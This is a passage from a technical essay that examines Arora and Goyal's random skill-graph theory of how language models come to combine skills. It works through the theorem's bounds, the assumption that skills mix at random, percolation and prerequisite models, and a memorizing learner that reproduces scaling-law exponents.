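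$$H(\theta) + k\theta\left(H(\alpha\beta) - \alpha\beta\log\frac{1}{\alpha} - (1-\alpha\beta)\log\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\right) < 0,$$

then with very high probability, for every set of wrong texts of that size, at least a share $1-\alpha$ of the skills have an error of at most $\beta\theta$. $H$ is the binary entropy, the unpredictability of a yes-or-no outcome:

$$H(x) = x\log\frac{1}{x} + (1-x)\log\frac{1}{1-x}.$$

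The large bracket is a familiar quantity with its sign reversed. Write

$$D(q\,\|\,\alpha) = q\log\frac{q}{\alpha} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-\alpha}$$

for the divergence between two yes-or-no distributions, one with probability $q$ of a yes and the other with probability $\alpha$. (It has the same form as the excess loss, with people's probabilities replaced by $q$ and the model's by $\alpha$.) The condition then becomes

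$$D(\alpha\beta\,\|\,\alpha) > \frac{H(\theta)}{k\theta}.$$

The left side measures how improbable it is, per link, that a share $\alpha\beta$ of the links from wrong texts lands where a share $\alpha$ is expected. The right side measures the opponent's freedom to choose the wrong texts, divided by the number of links from those texts.

For $\theta = 0.1$, the entropy $H(\theta)$ is 0.469 bits. Dividing by $\theta$ and then by $k = 8$ gives 0.586 for the right side. If $\alpha$ is 0.2, the divergence reaches 0.586 when $\alpha\beta$ is about 0.613, which makes $\beta$ about 3.07 and $\beta\theta$ about 0.31. The same calculation for other values of $k$ gives the third column below, which shows the highest error that at least 80 percent of the skills can have.

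| Skills per text | Limit from averaging alone | Limit from Theorem 8 | Actual worst case in a very large graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | none | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

With two skills per text, Theorem 8 narrowly fails to give a guarantee, because the right side is 2.345 bits and the divergence can't exceed $\log_2 5$, or 2.322. But the opponent can actually cause an error of at most 35 percent in the chosen fifth of the skills. With $k = 2$, 4 percent of texts have both skills in that fifth and 32 percent have one. Out of 1,000 texts, the worst 100 are therefore 40 with both and 60 with one, which account for 140 of the fifth's 400 links. Theorem 8 gives a weaker result because it multiplies the number of sets by a probability instead of using the worst set. The last column is based on the worst set at each $k$.

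Arora and Goyal conclude from the effect of $k$ that more complex text should be better at inducing skills, for example college texts compared with primary-school texts. They say this matches experts' intuition but know of no study that tests it. The theorem doesn't support this conclusion very well. At the same $\theta$, the average error over skills is 0.1 in every row of the table, so a larger $k$ spreads the errors more evenly without lowering their average.

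Theorem 14 extends the result to skills and texts that differ in frequency. The proof replaces each skill with identical copies in proportion to how common it is, then applies the uniform case. It also requires that no single text carry much weight. The guarantee keeps the same form, but "80 percent of the skills" now means skills that account for 80 percent of use. If thousands of rare skills together account for 1 percent of use, fewer than 8 percent of eight-skill texts need any of them, so a model with $\theta = 0.1$ could fail on all of those texts.

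### Doubling the size of the combination

Arora and Goyal extend the result from skills to combinations by joining texts end to end. If a larger model has half the loss, $\theta$ falls from 0.1 to 0.05. They pair the texts at random and treat each pair as one long text, which is wrong if either half is wrong. The larger model is then wrong on about 10 percent of the long texts, the same share as the smaller model on single texts. With $k = 8$, each long text needs 16 skills, which divide at random into eight pairs. If each pair counts as one composite skill, each long text needs eight composite skills. Theorem 8 therefore gives the same bound for pairs of skills as for single skills, so at least 80 percent of the pairs have an error of at most 31 percent.

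By Corollary 13, when the loss falls from $\delta$ to $\delta/k'$, the method gives the same guarantee for combinations of $k'$ skills as it previously gave for single skills. As a rule of thumb, multiplying both parameters and data by ten halves the excess loss. Each tenfold step therefore doubles the size of the combination that a model handles equally well, from one skill to two, then four, then eight. In a short talk, *Emergence of Complex Skills in LLMs*, Arora (2023) presented this doubling as the main result of the theory. Each step takes 100 times the compute, so eight-skill combinations take a million times the compute of single skills. If each step cuts the excess loss by only 40 percent, as in the Meta team's fit, eight-skill combinations take about four steps and a hundred million times the compute.

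Plain averaging gives a tighter bound here than the corollary. Adding six random skills to a random pair gives the skill set of a random text. The larger model gets 5 percent of texts wrong, so its average error on pairs is also 5 percent, and at least 80 percent of pairs must have an error of at most 25 percent. The corollary only gives a bound of 31 percent. For combinations of four, when the loss has halved again, averaging gives 12.5 percent and the corollary still gives 31. The corollary's bounds are looser because it counts a whole long text as wrong if there is a mistake anywhere in it.

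In this model, combinations of up to $k$ skills need no extra scaling, because the average error on them equals the average error on single skills at every scale. This fits the paper's abstract, where competence at combinations emerges "essentially at the same scaling and same rate" as competence at elementary skills. But the result follows from the definition of competence, under which the error rate for a combination is the error rate on the texts that contain it. The theorem adds a limit on how unevenly the errors can be distributed.

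The worked value of $\theta = 0.1$ is also lower than the models in the first section would reach. By Arora and Goyal's constants, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla has an excess loss of about 0.25, so $\theta$ could be as high as 0.5. With eight skills per text and $\alpha = 0.2$, the theorem's upper limit on the error is then above 100 percent, so it rules nothing out. Reducing the excess loss to 0.05 would take about 200 times as many parameters and tokens, or about 25 times as many under Epoch AI's refitted constants. The corollary describes a rate and can start from any loss, but it guarantees nothing about pairs of skills at the next scale unless the theorem guarantees something about single skills at the first.

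### Combinations absent from the training data

Arora and Goyal illustrate the corollary with a language that has 10,000 skills. They assume that a model trained on 10 billion tokens, about as many as GPT-2's generation used, is already good at single skills. The theorem doesn't establish this starting point, because at 10 billion tokens the data term of their formula alone is 0.65, which is high enough that the model could be wrong on every text. After three tenfold increases, to 10 trillion tokens, the model would be competent with most combinations of eight skills.

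With 10,000 skills, there are $10{,}000^8 = 10^{32}$ sequences of eight skills, or about $2.5\times10^{27}$ sets if order doesn't matter. Ten trillion tokens make 20 billion texts of 500 tokens. If each text needs exactly eight skills, the training data contain at most 20 billion of these sets, fewer than one in $10^{17}$. So the model must be competent at a vast number of combinations absent from its training data. Arora and Goyal compare this with Noam Chomsky's argument from the poverty of the stimulus, that children hear too little language to learn it from the examples alone.

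The count depends heavily on the number of skills and the size of the combination. Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Suggests Chatbots Can Understand Text* explains the argument with 1,000 skills and combinations of four, which gives $1{,}000^4$, or a trillion. Counting only sets of four different skills, regardless of order, gives about 41 billion. A text that needs eight skills contains 70 sets of four, so 20 billion such texts contain 1.4 trillion, an average of 34 per possible set. If skills mix evenly, a corpus of that size would include nearly all of the combinations. The article quotes Sébastien Bubeck, then at Microsoft Research, as saying that a model able to combine four of those thousand skills "must be doing generalization". With these numbers, the model need not be generalizing, at least in the sense of handling combinations absent from its training data. With 10,000 skills, however,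 the same corpus would include fewer than 1 percent of the sets of four.

When nearly all combinations of skills are new, the conclusion follows without a theorem about random graphs. If almost every fresh text requires a set of eight skills that never occurred together in training, then a model that gets 90 percent of fresh texts right succeeds on new sets about 90 percent of the time. The argument needs only low error on fresh text and skills that mix at random.

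### Slingshot generalization

Arora and Goyal call it slingshot generalization when a model is more competent than the number of training examples would seem to allow. Their key example is competence at combinations of skills not seen in training, but they introduce the idea with a thought experiment they call simplistic, in which every text needs just one skill.

Suppose that $S$ skills have equal shares of a corpus of $D$ tokens. By the scaling law, a model trained on the whole corpus has an excess loss that falls as $1/D^{0.28}$, leaving out the effect of model size, which stays fixed. A model of the same size trained only on the text for one skill would have $D/S$ tokens. If the same law held for it, its excess loss would be higher by a factor of $S^{0.28}$. With 10,000 skills, training on the text for all of them would therefore make the model's excess loss on each one about 13 times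 lower.

Arora and Goyal then compare the scaling law with classical learning theory. For a learner without a helpful inductive bias, the error after $n$ examples shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, and each skill has $D/S$ examples. If $S$ is much larger than $D^{0.44}$, the scaling law gives a lower error than the classical rate. This does not contradict the classical theory, because a learner with a suitable bias can beat that rate. They presume that the bias comes from the network's architecture and from structure that the skills share, much as a sixth language is easier to learn than a second.

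However, $D^{0.44}$ is a high threshold. For 10 trillion tokens it is about 500,000, far more than the 10,000 skills in their other example, so in that example the classical formula gives a lower error than the scaling law. The factor of 13 also depends on the scaling law for single-skill text having the same constants as the law for mixed text, which they do not measure. A narrow body of text might be much easier to learn than the whole web, in which case the benefit of mixing would be smaller.

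### Skills that succeed independently

A much simpler learner would show the same doubling as Corollary 13. Suppose that a model applies each skill correctly with probability $1-\varepsilon$, whatever else the text requires, and that failures at different skills are independent. It then fails at a combination of $k'$ skills with probability

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^{k'} \approx k'\varepsilon.$$

If the error per skill is $e/k'$, the error on a combination of $k'$ skills is about $e$. If a model's error on single skills falls from 10 percent to 5 percent, its error on pairs is 9.8 percent. If it falls again to 2.5 percent, its error on combinations of four is 9.6 percent. Each halving of the error per skill doubles the number of skills the model can combine with about the same error.

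So a model can improve on combinations of skills at the rate in the corollary without any special ability to combine them, and improvement at that rate shows only that its separate skills are reliable. Those skills must still work in combinations the model didn't see in training, which a model that had only memorized its training texts couldn't manage.

The experiment in Arora and Goyal's paper fits this baseline. They made 1,000 composite images with a handwritten digit in each quarter, and labelled each image with just one of its four digits, picked at random. A simple classifier trained on these labels, on top of a pretrained vision model, still identified all four digits in new images about 92 percent of the time. A classifier that reads each digit correctly 98 percent of the time, independently of the others, would also get all four right about 92 percent of the time.

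Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, trained image generators on simple coloured shapes and tested whether they could produce combinations of shape, colour and size that were missing from the training images. This ability appeared suddenly, like accuracy on the five-token answer in the previous section, because it depended on the product of the separate abilities. Part of this pattern is built into the accuracy score, which is the product of three probabilities, one each for shape, colour and size.

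The same arithmetic appears in research on AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks in many steps. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord considered agents with a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would need. Halving that chance doubles the length of task the agent completes at any given success rate. Ord later concluded that agents' failure rates probably decline as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) quotes this conclusion but argues that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't establish it either, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve. Averages over skill combinations have the same problem, since some combinations are harder than others.

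*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that dependence between an agent's steps can push joint success well above or well below the product of the separate success rates. Skills can also depend on each other. If two skills tend to fail on the same texts, the model does better on the pair than the product predicts, but if using one disrupts the other, it does worse.

*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) reports a severe case of disruption. The experiment added skills to trained language models by learning a block of 20 input vectors for each skill while leaving the model unchanged. One skill moves the first digit of a row to the end, so that 26647378 becomes 66473782. Another swaps the digits in each neighbouring pair, which turns the result into 66747328. When the models applied two skills in separate calls, with the output of the first as input to the second, average accuracy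 ranged from 88.2 to 100 percent across seven set-ups. When both blocks were in the same prompt, average accuracy never exceeded 7.6 percent. On the digit tasks, all 27 ordered pairs of skills had significantly lower accuracy than the product of the two skills' separate accuracies, on all four models.

The experiment shows that mastering two skills separately doesn't guarantee being able to use them together. But it isn't evidence that skills from pretraining interfere with each other, because these skills came from separate training runs, whereas a language model learns its skills from text that already mixes them. The digit skills also combined well with operations that had accompanied them in training, with a median accuracy of 100 percent.

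Arora and Goyal's theorem still holds despite this counterexample because their measure of competence at a skill already includes using it alongside other skills. They measure competence on texts that each need $k-1$ other skills as well, so a language model whose skills disrupted one another would get most texts wrong and score badly on the single skills too.

### What counts as a combination

The joined texts in Corollary 13 are more of a problem. Suppose the first text is about a council meeting and needs pronoun resolution, and the second is a recipe that needs division. A model that answers the questions on both gets credit for the pair, although it never used the two skills together. When two texts with eight skills each are joined, a random pair of skills comes from the same text in 7 cases out of 15. For combinations of eight skills, almost all the credit comes from combining successes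 on separate texts. The method joins eight texts with 64 skills between them, and the chance that eight skills picked at random all come from one text is about two in a billion.

The earlier averaging argument doesn't join texts, so it does cover skills that one text needs together. But it shows that those skills are used together only if we assume that a text's questions can't be answered without all of its skills. It also covers combinations of at most $k$ skills, because no text needs more than $k$.

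The theory does not define what it means to combine skills, and its proof has no separate term for composition. In *Skill-Mix* (2023), which reports tests of skill combinations, Arora, Goyal and colleagues write that the theory "did not need to specify what it means to 'combine' skills". They present this as a sign of its generality, and it does let the proof cover any kind of text. Some later work takes the result to mean more. In *Skill Neologisms* (2026), Berthon and colleagues restate the framework so that understanding a text requires mastery of its skills "as well as their composition", and then cite the doubling of combination size as a link between scaling and the ability to compose skills.

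Other theories with a skill graph define combination precisely and reach different conclusions. In *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024), a model can compose two skills only if they occurred together often enough in training and it has learned their prerequisites. The theory links every two skills that the model can compose. In a large random graph, the linked groups stay small while the average skill has less than one link. Above one link, a single large group forms, and at two links it contains about 80 percent of the skills. The ability to compose skills therefore appears abruptly instead of growing in step with the individual skills. *A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners* (2024) also links learned skills that appear in the same text, and its analysis of those links assumes that the model learns each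 skill independently of the others. Arora and Goyal avoid that assumption by allowing any pattern of errors.

They answer the charge of claiming too much by saying that they count errors conservatively. One wrong answer counts against every skill in the text, since they see no general way, even for a human, to attribute the error to particular skills. When texts are joined, one wrong answer makes the whole joined text count as wrong. In the Princeton lecture *Emergent behaviors in LLMs and our current understanding*, Chen and Arora (2024) call the result "minimum guaranteed competence" and add that a model could do better in practice.

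That holds for wrong answers, but a correct answer counts in favor of every skill in the text, however the model reached it. A model that always takes "they" to mean the subject of the main clause will confidently choose the councilmen, and will get credit for causality and for knowledge of demonstrations without using either. The guarantee is therefore a minimum only if the questions require all the skills that the graph assigns to them.

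Arora and Goyal state several limits of their theory besides the restriction to text from the training distribution. The model may fail to learn many skills and combinations, and on some texts it may misapply those it does learn. Real text also falls into clusters, such as everyday prose, science and computer code, and the theory can't predict how fast the loss falls within each. If everyday prose makes up 90 percent of the text and its loss drops from 0.10 to 0.04 while the loss on science stays at 0.30, the average still drops by 45 percent, from 0.12 to 0.066. Judged by the overall average, the model would be close to handling combinations twice as large, but it would have made no progress in science.

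## Whether skills in real text mix at random

The theorem about skill combinations depends on premise 6, that nature draws the skills for each text independently. Arora and Goyal defend this premise with Winograd's sentence about councilmen who refuse demonstrators a permit. To understand it, a reader has to resolve the pronoun "they" and know something about causes, permits and demonstrations. Another sentence with an ambiguous pronoun might be about a hospital or a football match, so a reader would need very different sets of skills across a random sample of such sentences.

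That is convincing for pronouns, which appear in every kind of text, but much less so for calculus. Suppose one text in a thousand needs calculus, one in a thousand needs knowledge of sonnets, and one in a hundred needs algebra. If skills mixed independently, only 1 percent of calculus texts would need algebra, and a corpus of 20 billion texts would include about 20,000 that need both calculus and knowledge of sonnets. In reality, almost every calculus text needs algebra, and hardly anyone has written a sonnet that needs calculus.

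### Where the proof needs independence

Clustering by topic weakens the proof the most. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 texts were wrong and each text used eight skills. An opponent who chose which texts were wrong couldn't raise the error in one fifth of the skills above about 31 percent, because so few texts drew all their skills from that fifth.

Suppose that the skills divide into five equal topics, and that each text draws all eight of its skills from one topic. Each topic then has 200 texts, and the opponent can put all 100 errors into the same topic. The average error on that topic's skills is 50 percent, which is also the limit from averaging alone, so the theorem's improvement over averaging disappears. Even if half of all texts mixed skills from every topic, each topic would still have 100 texts of its own, and the result would be the same. This pattern can also arise without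 an opponent, since a model that has seen little mathematics will make many of its mistakes there.

A low loss is weak evidence about combinations that almost never occur, because the theorem weights skills and combinations by how often texts use them. If hardly any text needs both calculus and sonnets, a model can fail at that pair every time without any measurable effect on its loss. If skills occurred independently, two fairly common skills would also occur together fairly often, so a low loss would be evidence about the pair.

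Prerequisites do less harm. If every calculus text also needs algebra, competence at the pair is the same as competence at calculus. If the eight skills in every text came in four fixed pairs like this, each text would involve only four independent draws, and the theorem's limit on the error would rise from 31 percent to 40 percent, the same as for four skills per text. This limit is weaker, but still better than the 50 percent from averaging.

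The independence assumption also ignores that some skills depend on others. Arora and Goyal expect a language model to become competent sooner at more frequent skills, and at combinations that include them. In their theory, the model learns algebra before calculus if more texts need algebra, and calculus's dependence on algebra doesn't affect the order.

### Several clusters of text

Arora and Goyal allow for topics by dividing the corpus into skill clusters, such as newspapers, science, mathematics and computer code. The clusters share one list of skills, but each text belongs to a single cluster, and skills mix at random within each cluster. A model's competence at a skill can differ between clusters, so it can be good at algebra in newspapers and bad at it in science.

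The theorem then applies to each cluster separately, using the share of texts that the model gets wrong in that cluster. In the five-topic example, the model gets 10 percent of all texts wrong but 50 percent of the texts in the worst topic. At that rate, the theorem no longer limits the error on the worst fifth of that topic's skills, but it still caps the average error on the worst half at about 79 percent. A fall in the overall loss doesn't show which clusters improved, and Arora and Goyal say they can't predict this because they have no account of how training works. They connect this gap to the lack, in 2023, of detailed studies of scaling laws for different kinds of text. They also leave clusters within clusters to future work.

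This extension preserves the theorem by assuming that skills are independent within each cluster. Within mathematics, for example, calculus and algebra are still drawn independently. Each text also belongs to only one cluster, so a sonnet about calculus has to count as either poetry or mathematics, and it would be very rare in both.

### Learning one new skill at a time

In *A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners*, Liao, Chang and Hong keep the random skill graph but add an explicit learner. Their simplest learner can learn a skill from a text only if it already knows every other skill the text requires. For example, if it knows neither algebra nor calculus, it can't learn either from a text that requires both. Once it learns algebra from another text, it can learn calculus from the first one.

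Each skill learned can therefore make other texts useful, and with enough texts this sets off a cascade. Write $c$ for the average number of skills per text, $R$ for the number of training texts per skill, and $p$ for the share of new texts that the learner fails to understand after training. Then

$$p = 1 - e^{-c\,e^{-cR(1-p)}}.$$

The inner exponential, $e^{-cR(1-p)}$, is the share of skills the learner lacks. The learner understands a text only if it has all the skills in that text. With five skills per text and two training texts per skill, the formula predicts that the learner acquires about 11 percent of the skills and understands only about 1 percent of new texts. With 2.5 training texts per skill, it acquires practically all the skills.

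The learner also associates two skills if it knows both and they occur in the same training text. With five skills per text, these associations connect nearly every skill into one network at the same threshold of about 2.5 texts per skill. With an average of one skill per text, the learner acquires skills gradually from the start. But few texts connect them, so a large network appears only at about 1.5 texts per skill.

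None of this happens in Arora and Goyal's model, where competence rises gradually as the loss falls. Arora and Goyal also conclude that texts with more skills are better for learning, but in the theory described here, such texts raise the threshold from about 1 text per skill when each text needs three skills to about 1.5 when each needs four and 2.5 when each needs five. These numbers depend heavily on the learner. A learner that can take in two unfamiliar skills at once needs only about 0.6 texts per skill when each text needs five skills.

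Liao, Chang and Hong then add prerequisites. Each specialized skill requires several basic ones, and the learner studies basic texts first. This produces two thresholds. Their example has three skills per text and an average of three basic skills required for each specialized one. The learner makes little progress on specialized texts until it has studied about one basic text per basic skill, however many specialized texts it gets.

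They also consider subjects that have no prerequisites but appear in the same texts, as law and chemistry do in a patent dispute. Their equations link the subjects, and in their worked example with two groups of skills, both groups pass the threshold at the same point. In Arora and Goyal's extension, by contrast, each cluster can improve at its own rate.

These predictions are about an idealized learner, and Liao, Chang and Hong report no experiments with language models. They acknowledge that nobody knows how a neural network learns a skill from a text, and that a real model can learn a skill partially, which their idealized learner can't. Partial learning can turn a sharp threshold into a gradual rise, so their theory is more useful for showing how prerequisites could affect learning than for predicting when a real model will acquire an ability.

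### Skills in layers

Nayak and Varshney use the same kind of learner in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* but arrange the skills in many layers. The model first learns simple concepts from texts. It acquires a skill once it has learned all the skill's prerequisites in the layer below and at least one concept connected with the skill.

Nayak and Varshney assume that a model can combine two skills in the same layer if they often occurred together in training or if a chain of such pairs connects them. For example, if many texts combine calculus with popular explanation, and many others combine popular explanation with verse, the model can combine calculus with verse. They don't derive this rule from anything about training.

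Under this rule, the model can combine any skills in the large group that forms once the average skill has more than one link. A task that needs four skills from one layer succeeds if all four belong to the group, so its accuracy is at least the group's share of the skills raised to the fourth power:

| Average links per skill | Share of skills in the large group | Minimum accuracy on a four-skill task |
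|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 12% |
| 2 | 80% | 40% |
| 3 | 94% | 78% |

Layers also produce plateaus. Suppose a benchmark has questions on algebra and calculus but none in between. As the model grows, the score jumps when algebra skills become connected, stays level for a while, and jumps again when calculus skills do. In Nayak and Varshney's illustration, the task draws on three separate ranges of layers, weighted 40, 40 and 20 percent, and the score rises in three steps. A plateau might therefore mean that another jump is coming. If the questions instead cover one broad range of layers, the score rises smoothly.

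The independent model predicts no such plateau while the loss is still falling steadily. But a plateau doesn't show that the layers exist, because scores would also level off on a test with many wrong answer keys. Nayak and Varshney's model includes prerequisites, but it still treats links between skills within each layer as random, so it doesn't group skills by topic.

### Skills in classes

Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, did build topics into their data. They invented a language with 900 entities and 18,000 properties, and divided both among ten classes that don't overlap. In their examples, a man can walk and a telephone can ring, but not the other way round. Within each class, they linked entities to a random 15 percent of the properties. They then trained a GPT-style language model to produce sentences, unscramble them, and write sentences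 with given words.

The model learned in three phases. After about 100 training steps, its sentences were grammatical. At around 1,000 steps, it suddenly began to match subjects, verbs and objects correctly. It still scored only a little over 10 percent at matching entities with descriptive properties, about what guessing among ten classes would give. Later this score rose to 30 to 35 percent.

Lubana and colleagues calculated that a model which only remembered the pairs in its training data could have scored at most about 20 percent. Their model was therefore correctly accepting pairs it had never seen. This is better evidence of an inductive bias than a scaling law, because the researchers made the data and know which pairs it contained.

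Their explanation is percolation, the physicists' term for the point at which scattered links join into one large network. A training sentence that combines an entity with a property creates a link between them. If the training data include a stoic lawyer, a stoic man and a walking man, a chain connects "lawyer" to "walk" through "stoic" and "man", and the model can infer that lawyers walk. Such chains are rare when there are few links, because the network is in small pieces. When the number of links passes roughly the square root of the product of the number of entities and the number of properties, one piece grows to include a large part of the network.

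If this is right, the transition should come twice as late in a language with four times as many properties. When Lubana and colleagues varied the number of descriptive properties, the transition in matching scaled with the square root of that number, as predicted. But quadrupling the number of properties delayed the ability to unscramble descriptive sentences much more, by a factor of about eight, and they don't explain why.

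Unlike the independent model, the percolation account predicts which unseen combinations a learner will manage. The learner can infer a pair if a chain connects its two parts, but no amount of inference will join parts that lie in separate pieces of the network. That is the correct outcome in the invented language, where, for example, telephones can't walk. But a sonnet about calculus is possible, just rare, and a learner that generalizes within classes may treat it as a mistake unless enough texts connect mathematics with verse.

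The experiment also shows that dependence between skills can help a learner. If every entity had a random selection of properties from the whole language, seeing a lawyer described as stoic would not help the model predict whether lawyers walk. The classes give the model a rule to learn, which lets it generalize to pairs it has not seen.

### The order in which language models learn

Liu and colleagues looked for prerequisites among the skills that ordinary language models learn. Of their 91 tasks, 53 are simple and 38 are composite, meaning that they chain simple operations together. One composite task turns "run" into "RUNNING" by forming the *-ing* form and capitalizing it. Another turns "hello" into "BONJOUR" by translating it into French and capitalizing it. The researchers expected models to reach a fixed accuracy on each composite task no earlier than on its components.

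This was true in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 cases the composite task came before one of its components (a weak inversion), and in 3 it came before both (a strong one).

Skills that succeed independently would give the same order as the 54 cases, and would produce no inversions, so the order doesn't show that composite skills depend on simpler ones. If a model is right 85 percent of the time on one operation and, independently, 90 percent on another, it gets both right about 77 percent of the time. At a threshold of 80 percent, it therefore passes both simple tasks and fails the composite one.

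Some of the 22 inversions may come from the design of the tasks. All three strong inversions involve finding a first letter. The example for the simple task gives the model a whole sentence, while the examples for the composite tasks give it a single word, so the simple task may be harder than the step it is meant to represent in the composite tasks.

In another, more informative test, Liu and colleagues tried to predict a composite task's accuracy throughout training from the curves of other tasks that produce similar activity inside the model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was about 0.11 when they used all the other tasks and about 0.24 when they used only simple ones. Composite tasks therefore seem to share something that their components lack, perhaps the process of combining skills. Part of the difference may come from having fewer tasks to predict from.

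Different models reached 80 percent accuracy on the tasks in similar orders, with a mean rank correlation of 0.81 between pairs of models and a range of 0.64 to 0.93. Amber's training data was mostly natural language, while Crystal's included much more code, yet the correlation between these two 7-billion-parameter models was 0.87. So changing the mix of topics had little effect on the order, at least for these short tasks, few of which belong to a specialized subject.

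The agreement was weaker when Liu and colleagues instead timed each model's rise to 80 percent of its own best score. The mean correlation fell to 0.50, and for one pair of models it was only 0.08. They explain that a weak model can reach most of its own best score early without being able to do the task. For example, a model whose best score is 10 percent needs to reach only 8 percent. That is a good reason to prefer fixed thresholds, but it means the models become competent at tasks in a similar order, and don't necessarily start learning them in a similar order. Tasks that a model never learned also tie for last place in its order. These ties probably make the models look more alike, because many tasks that involve spelling a word backwards stayed near zero throughout.

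### Old and new combinations within a topic

Prerequisites mostly affect when and in what order a model learns skills. A model can't do calculus before it learns algebra, and its calculus score may stay flat before it jumps, so Arora and Goyal's steady doubling of combination size poorly predicts when a model will learn a particular skill. But texts that need calculus still add to the loss until the model learns both skills, so prerequisites are no reason to think that it can reach a very low loss on those texts without learning both.

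Topics matter more, because they reduce the number of combinations that are really new. Return to the language with 10,000 skills and a corpus of 20 billion texts with eight skills each, and suppose that every text stays within one topic:

- **100 topics of 100 skills.** The number of possible sets of eight falls from about $2.5\times10^{27}$ to about $1.9\times10^{13}$. The corpus can include only about one in 900 of them, so nearly every fresh text still needs a new set.
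- **250 topics of 40 skills.** There are only about 19 billion possible sets. If they are equally common, about two thirds of fresh texts need a set that already occurred in training.

Smaller combinations stop being new sooner. With 100 topics of 100 skills each, there are about 390 million sets of four skills from the same topic, and each appears in the corpus about 3,600 times on average. If skills mixed freely across topics, the corpus would include fewer than 1 percent of all possible sets of four.

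The argument that a model must generalize can therefore hold even if skills cluster a good deal, as long as texts need many skills and topics are broad. Nobody has counted the skills in a real topic, so it isn't clear which of these cases is closer to ordinary text.

Plain averaging doesn't require the skills to be independent. If we repeatedly pick a random text and then a random pair of the skills it needs, the average error on the pairs equals the share of texts that the model gets wrong. Dependence only changes how much each pair counts in that average, so calculus with algebra counts far more than calculus with sonnets, which almost no text needs together.

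Dependence between skills weakens the argument when combinations cross topics. A low loss is good evidence that a model can handle new combinations of the kind that people often write, but finding out whether it can combine skills that rarely appear together, such as calculus and sonnet writing, requires a direct test.

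## Whether a power law by itself shows an inductive bias

A learner that can only remember what it has seen also produces a power law, and with suitable data it has the same data exponent as Chinchilla. The scaling law is therefore not by itself evidence of the right inductive bias, and a direct test is still needed.

### A learner that only remembers

*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) describes the simplest such learner. Each training example is an item with a label, such as a word with its grammatical category. Item $i$ appears with probability $p_i$, and its label never changes. The learner stores every example. It gives the stored label if it has seen the item before and fails if the item is new.

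To find its error after $n$ examples, take one item at a time. The next item is $i$ with probability $p_i$, and none of the $n$ stored examples is $i$ with probability $(1-p_i)^n$. The learner fails if both happen, so its expected error is

$$E_n = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n.$$

How this sum falls as $n$ grows depends on how common the different items are. If there are $m$ equally common items, the sum equals $(1-1/m)^n$, or about $e^{-n/m}$. The error then falls exponentially and is below 1 percent once there are five times as many examples as items.

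Now suppose that the items follow a Zipf distribution, with $p_i = c\,i^{-(1+a)}$ for some positive $a$. An item much more common than one in $n$ is almost certainly in the store, and one much rarer almost certainly isn't. The learner therefore knows roughly the items up to the rank $r$ at which $p_r = 1/n$, which gives $r = (cn)^{1/(1+a)}$. Its error is about the total frequency of all the rarer items:

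$$E_n \approx \sum_{i>r} c\,i^{-(1+a)} \approx \frac{c}{a}\,r^{-a} \propto n^{-a/(1+a)}.$$

So the error falls as $n^{-b}$ with $b = a/(1+a)$. The sharp cutoff at $r$ is a simplification, but the exact integral changes only the constant factor. Novikov (2026) gives a full proof in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems* and notes that researchers had independently found the same formula in studies of debugging, assembly and repair work.

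If $a$ is 0.39, then $b$ is 0.39/1.39, or 0.28, which is the data exponent in the Chinchilla formula as Arora and Goyal print it. With an unlimited supply of items, the learner fails on about 14.5 percent of draws after 1,000 examples, 7.6 percent after 10,000 and 4.0 percent after 100,000. Each tenfold increase in data divides the error by 1.9, as it does the data term in the formula. The error falls only because fewer of the test items are new, and the learner still fails on every new item, however many examples it has stored.

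These figures are error rates, while scaling laws describe cross-entropy loss, but the exponent can be the same for both. If the learner gives each of $V$ possible labels the same probability whenever an item is new, its average excess loss is $\log V$ times its error rate. The power-law term also remains when some of the loss is irreducible. Hutter considers noisy labels, where the learner has to average what it has stored. For yes-or-no labels and squared error, the loss is then a floor, plus a term that shrinks as $1/n$, plus the same $n^{-b}$ term.

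The match at 0.28 is no evidence that language models memorize in this way, because every $b$ between 0 and 1 corresponds to some $a$, and 0.39 is the value that gives 0.28. (Epoch AI's refitted data exponent of 0.37 would need an $a$ of about 0.58.) Single words wouldn't give an $a$ of 0.39. In the book that Hutter examined, word frequencies fell with an $a$ close to zero, which would make $b$ close to zero too. Hutter calls his learner "totally unrealistic" as a model of deep learning, though he believes that it captures a true reason for the scaling laws. It doesn't have to be realistic to serve as a counterexample, as long as it produces the curve without the bias.

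An exponent of 0.28 also gives a slower rate than the classical $1/\sqrt{n}$. Hutter conjectures that rates this slow require data of unbounded complexity, in which there is always something rarer left to learn.

### Skills learned in order of frequency

Other theories derive the power law from skills. In the quantization model, which Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023, a network's knowledge comes in discrete pieces called quanta, and the network learns the most frequently useful ones first. If the frequencies follow a Zipf distribution, many abrupt gains add up to a smooth loss curve.

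The mathematics is nearly the same as Hutter's. A model with room for $N$ skills learns the $N$ most frequent, and the skills it lacks have a total frequency proportional to $N^{-a}$. If data is the limit instead, the model lacks the skills that appear too rarely in its training data, and the loss falls as $n^{-a/(1+a)}$.

This theory links the two exponents in a scaling law, so we can check one against the other. Chinchilla's size exponent of 0.34 implies a data exponent of 0.34 divided by 1.34, or 0.25, which is fairly close to the reported 0.28. But Epoch AI's refit has a size exponent of 0.35 and a data exponent of 0.37, where the theory predicts 0.26. In the theory, the data exponent is always smaller than the size exponent, but in the refit it is larger. This counts against the simplest version of the theory, in which the number of skills a model can hold is proportional to its number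 of parameters.

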